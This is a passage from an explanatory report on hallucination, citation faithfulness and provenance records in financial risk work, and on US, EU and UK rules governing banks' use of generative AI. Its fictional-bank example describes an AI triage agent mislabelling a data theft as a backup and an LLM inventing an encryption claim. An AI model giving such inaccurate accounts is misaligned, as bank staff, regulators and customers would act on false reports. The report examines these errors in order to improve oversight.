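In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. The model switched its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other developers had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better.

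Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test measures how easily a few matching words can attract a citation, which is slightly different. A model that answered from memory might keep its original citation and pass. Khan and Bhuyan also accept that a model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite the altered one, since it now contains the matching words.

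*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from inside another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The study swapped parts of the model's internal activity between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the point where it gave the answer was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that a model can produce an answer and its citation by partly separate processes, though larger models may work differently.

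For a single report, whether the source supports the figure matters more than whether the model used the source. If page 12 contains the £40 figure, a reader can check it there even if the model produced it from memory. Use becomes important when the bank updates its sources, because a model that relies on memory could go on giving £40 after the bank has replaced the survey. To test for this, the bank could change £40 to £43 in a copy of the document and ask the model again. If the answer is still £40, the model probably isn't taking the figure from the document.

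### A pilot on financial risk documents

The test closest to a bank's own work is a pilot on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, published in the Journal of Operational Risk in June 2026, reports that the hallucination rate fell from 14.2% to 3.1% with a package of controls. Its author, Krishan Kumar Sharma, is an expert from Citigroup (Cruz, 2026, *Editor's Letter*).

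The abstract credits the fall to "structured governance" as a whole and gives no separate result for provenance, so source records might account for most of the improvement or none of it. Researchers could test this by running the same excerpts with no controls, with source records only, with the other controls only, and with all the controls. The 14.2% rate can't be a share of the 100 excerpts, because 14.2% of 100 is not a whole number. Sharma may have counted individual claims or repeated answers.

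The pilot used GPT-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, throughout. This was sensible, because a change of model partway through could have produced the improvement. But neither rate describes the models of late 2026. The controls removed 78% of the hallucinations, and a bank can't assume they would remove the same proportion of a newer model's hallucinations. If that model has a 2% hallucination rate without the controls, the remaining errors may be the ones the controls are worst at catching.

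### What a complete record can't fix

A provenance record can correctly identify a source that is wrong, so a reader needs to know something about the source's quality as well as its location. When Qian added false sentences to threat reports, a record would have pointed to exactly the right line, even though that line was false. The fictional bank's survey was honest but old.

The record also covers only the evidence that somebody used. At the fictional bank, the triage agent could have accurately cited a search that returned nothing, and the record still would not have shown that the search tool lacked the server's logs. A record should therefore list known gaps, such as units that have not reported or systems that nobody could search.

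If a quarterly board report contains 150 figures and each provenance record takes six minutes, keeping the records adds 15 hours of work every quarter. Software can save the model version, prompt and calculations automatically, but people still have to state the assumptions and check the passages. Banks may need some of these logs for regulators anyway. ODNI allows exemptions from ICD 206, and in a crisis analysts may issue a report first and add missing sources within 30 days. A bank could similarly limit full records to figures that might change a decision.

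A final risk is that nobody reads the records. If readers open 5% of them and notice 80% of the faults in those they open, they will find only 4% of all the faults. A bank could measure the share they find by planting faulty records, as in the review queue. It could also put the most important detail next to the figure, as in "£2.4 million, based on retailers' costs in 2017 and 2018", so that board members see the warning even if they never open the record.

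## What regulators and standards bodies require

ODNI's sourcing rules bind US intelligence analysts. Banks, brokers and insurers face a mixture of laws, guidance and voluntary standards. A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a law. Guidance describes what a regulator considers sensible, and the regulator may question a firm that ignores it but usually imposes no penalty for that alone. A voluntary standard is binding only if a contract or a law refers to it.

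These texts are evidence of what the authorities want, not of what works.

### US banking guidance leaves out generative AI

From 2011, US banks followed the model risk guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that this definition is narrower than the one in SR 11-7.

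Under this definition, a system that predicts loan defaults is a model, but simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules are not. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving".

For the models it does cover, the guidance discusses testing during development, checking that the underlying theory is sound, and comparing predictions with outcomes. It also discusses assigning clear responsibilities and validating products bought from other companies.

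If the fictional bank were American, the guidance would not apply to any of its four errors. Three came from generative or agentic AI, which closed the alert, invented the encryption and wrote the £40,000 scenario. The fourth, the dashboard's 96.3%, is simple arithmetic.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if they have significant exposure to model risk. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC says non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) has the same sentence but refers to non-compliance "alone", which makes it clearer that an examiner can still object if poor model management leads to something unsafe.

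Banks still have to control the excluded tools. *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, by the software company Cutover, quotes a passage from the guidance under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything not covered. Most banks had already avoided validating Microsoft's Copilot by classing it as a productivity tool, an argument they no longer need under the new guidance.

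The agencies also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have done so. The request would ask the public for opinions and would not impose any duties on banks.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a second document, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which does cover generative AI. It announces a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" (SI) in ordinary business. James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). He also signed the April document.

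The OCC's use of the term "superintelligence" (SI) is misleading because it includes even a chatbot that summarises emails. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses the term for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". AI researchers usually use it for systems far more capable than people.

The OCC also used AI to prepare the framework, and according to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The footnote doesn't name the AI model or describe what the reviewer changed, both of which a good provenance record would include.

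The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners. It creates no new expectations for banks, and they don't have to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably read it closely anyway. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, notes that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase, however simple or sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. This is sensible, but banks could read the example as permission to neglect controls on drafting tools. At the fictional bank, the LLM that invented the encryption was only drafting an internal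 log entry, and its mistake lowered a loss estimate in the risk register.

Morrison Foerster describes two forms of human control. A person either reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it (human in the loop) or monitors the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene (human on the loop). The choice may depend on the possible consequences, how easily the bank could reverse an action and how many actions there are.

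Only the second definition mentions practical ability, so an analyst with just 72 seconds to approve each closed alert would still count as in the loop under the first.

The framework allows the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests to vary with the importance of the use. It also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Monitoring rare events matters for alert triage because attacks are rare. The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't require banks to reach any particular accuracy.

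A bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it can access, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The OCC suggests doing this before deployment and again after a major change. Such a list might have exposed the fault behind the fictional theft, because someone comparing it with the bank's servers could have noticed that the triage agent could not access one server's logs. Data governance may also cover where data came from (its lineage) and the new data that prompts, outputs and logs create.

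The OCC lists independent challenge alongside internal audit as a way to get evidence that controls keep working. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. At the fictional bank, a second team would also have needed evidence that didn't come from the triage agent's search tool.

Examiners may find it hard to criticise a bank for lacking these controls. On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the standards as a move away from concerns about process and documentation. Human review is a process and a provenance record is documentation, so an examiner would probably have to link the absence of either to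 a financial risk before criticising the bank.

### State examiners

The OCC's framework is for its own examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Their share of banking assets is much smaller, because several of the largest banks have national charters. In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI.

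The playbook is also optional for examiners, but a bank that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers. In practice, examiners' questions may have more effect than any document's formal status. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, five months before the OCC published its framework.

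### What FINRA suggests to brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, describes hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. FINRA's examples include misinterpreting a rule and giving wrong client or market data, either of which could affect a decision.

FINRA suggests that firms monitor generative AI in three ways:

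- storing logs of prompts and outputs
- tracking which model version they used and when
- having people check outputs, including regular checks for errors and bias

With these logs, a firm could work out the prompt, the model used and the output. But they wouldn't necessarily show whether a source supports a claim. FINRA adds that the many steps an AI agent takes can make its results hard to trace.

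The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules bind firms whatever technology they use. The rules require firms to supervise their business, keep records of it, and avoid misleading communications with the public. A broker who sends a client an invented figure is subject to the same rules whether a person or an LLM wrote it. An invented figure in an internal risk report is less likely to break a rule directly.

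### NIST on confabulation and provenance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 600-1, a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, in July 2024. It lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination. The guide notes an objection that the word "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software.

NIST defines confabulation as confidently presenting false content. The definition includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the model wrote earlier. The misplaced facts in Qian's tests on threat reports would usually count, because the output departs from the report even when each detail is real.

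The guide recommends checking the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during use. It also lists automation bias among the risks of how people and AI work together.

NIST AI 600-1 uses "provenance" mostly to mean labels on content, such as watermarks and metadata, rather than records of evidence. Its advice on checking citations is therefore more useful for risk analysis than most of its advice on provenance.

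The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the broader framework that the guide accompanies. The plan did not list confabulation among the topics to remove, but a bank that refers to the guide in its own policies should still record which version it used.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a binding law. It places its strictest duties on the providers that develop "high-risk" systems and the deployers that use them. It can also cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

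Three of the articles deal with records, information and human review:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system works.
- **Article 13** requires providers to give deployers instructions that include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the conditions that could make it less reliable and how to interpret its output.
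- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system.

Article 15 also requires accuracy "appropriate" to the system's purpose but sets no numerical threshold. A lender would still have to test a credit scoring system on its own applicants, because accuracy can vary between populations.

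The duty to stay aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since faulty advice can mislead even doctors trained to use AI. Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't mention time or independent evidence, which reviewers also need.

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Banks keep them with the records they hold under financial services law. The logs mainly record how the system operated, so a complete set may not include the source of every figure.

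### Which risk uses count as high-risk

Two of the high-risk uses are central to financial risk analysis: assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Deciding whether people qualify for public benefits is also high-risk.

Much of the work described in earlier sections falls outside the Act's high-risk list. The credit category exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it covers only individuals, so credit decisions about companies are also outside it. Pricing for car or home insurance is not on the list either. AI that protects critical infrastructure can be high-risk as a safety component, but the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, such as an alert triage system.

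None of the fictional bank's four errors would come from a high-risk system under this list. An LLM that summarises threat reports, writes loss scenarios or adds commentary to a dashboard doesn't assess an individual's credit or insurance. However, BCBS 239 covers the completeness of risk data at the largest banks.

A system on the list is also exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. This exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals, so it is unlikely to help a company that sells credit scores.

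The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply to credit scoring and insurance pricing from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply to lenders, nobody can study lenders' compliance to find out whether Articles 12 to 14 reduce errors.

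### When a label starts a legal deadline

Misclassification has direct legal consequences when a firm's duty to report an incident depends on how it classifies the event. These three rules set different deadlines:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US bank incident notification rule | The bank determines that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted its business, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours |
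| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The financial firm classifies a technology incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after it became aware of the incident |
| UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) | The organisation becomes aware of a breach of personal data | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |

If the fictional bank's triage agent had escalated the alert and an analyst had recognised the theft at 10:00 on Tuesday, the bank would have had until 10:00 on Friday to report it under UK GDPR. Because the agent labelled the theft a backup, nobody recognised the breach and the bank reported nothing.

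Under UK GDPR, an organisation generally has to tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk, unless encryption made their data unreadable to the thief. If somebody later discovered the theft and relied on the log entry's false claim about encryption, the bank might also wrongly decide that it didn't need to warn its customers.

The same theft might not trigger the US rule, because copying a file doesn't necessarily disrupt a bank's business. If the bank determined at 10:00 on Tuesday that serious disruption was likely, it would have until 22:00 on Wednesday to notify its regulator. Besides separating attacks from harmless events, triage therefore has to establish what the attacker took and which services the attack affected. If an LLM fills in either answer without evidence, the bank can make the wrong legal decision.

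The US reporting period starts when the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred, so a slow investigation delays the deadline. DORA's limit of 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident prevents it from gaining time by classifying the incident slowly, but wouldn't help if the AI closed the alert and nobody looked at it again. European data protection guidelines treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. A bank could argue that it wasn't reasonably certain, and a regulator could reply that the bank's systems had flagged the transfer at 2:14 and that the bank should have investigated properly.

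### Flexible guidance or binding rules

The April guidance divided opinion in the United States. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the room it creates for responsible innovation. The article agrees that SR 11-7 was a bad fit for LLMs, because it was built for statistical models that give the same output every time. It adds that uncertainty about how to apply SR 11-7 was slowing down even careful banks.

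But the author sees a risk in removing even an ill-fitting framework without replacing it. The author also questions how voluntary "guidance" is. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. A bank could therefore read the new guidance as optional and later find that examiners expect more.

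The other main argument for flexibility is the speed at which AI changes. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, writes that regulators have signalled that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks must face the risks regardless. The EU's experience partly supports the point about speed, because the credit-scoring duties it adopted in 2024 will take effect more than three years later, when banks may be using quite different systems. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

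State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the policies that make it harder to criticise banks. She argues that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed as AI increases the risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Regulators seem to share some of this concern. Six people familiar with the matter said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

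How banks treated Copilot while SR 11-7 was still in place is evidence against relying on guidance alone. A bank saves money immediately by checking less, but the harm may come later and fall partly on its customers. A binding rule would also protect careful banks from being undercut by competitors that check less.

Binding rules can also fail if they require a step without requiring that it work. A bank could truthfully tell an examiner that a person reviews every email, even if its reviewers missed as many of an AI's errors as the analysts in Bono's phishing trial did. None of the texts described here requires a bank to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. A rule could require that measurement and let the bank choose its methods, which would meet part of the industry's objection to detailed requirements.

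Nobody has yet compared error rates under the two approaches. Researchers could plant the same errors in the review queues of European and American lenders, before and after the EU's duties apply to credit scoring in December 2027, and count how many each group catches. Testing at both times would help separate the effect of the duties from differences in staff, software and customers.
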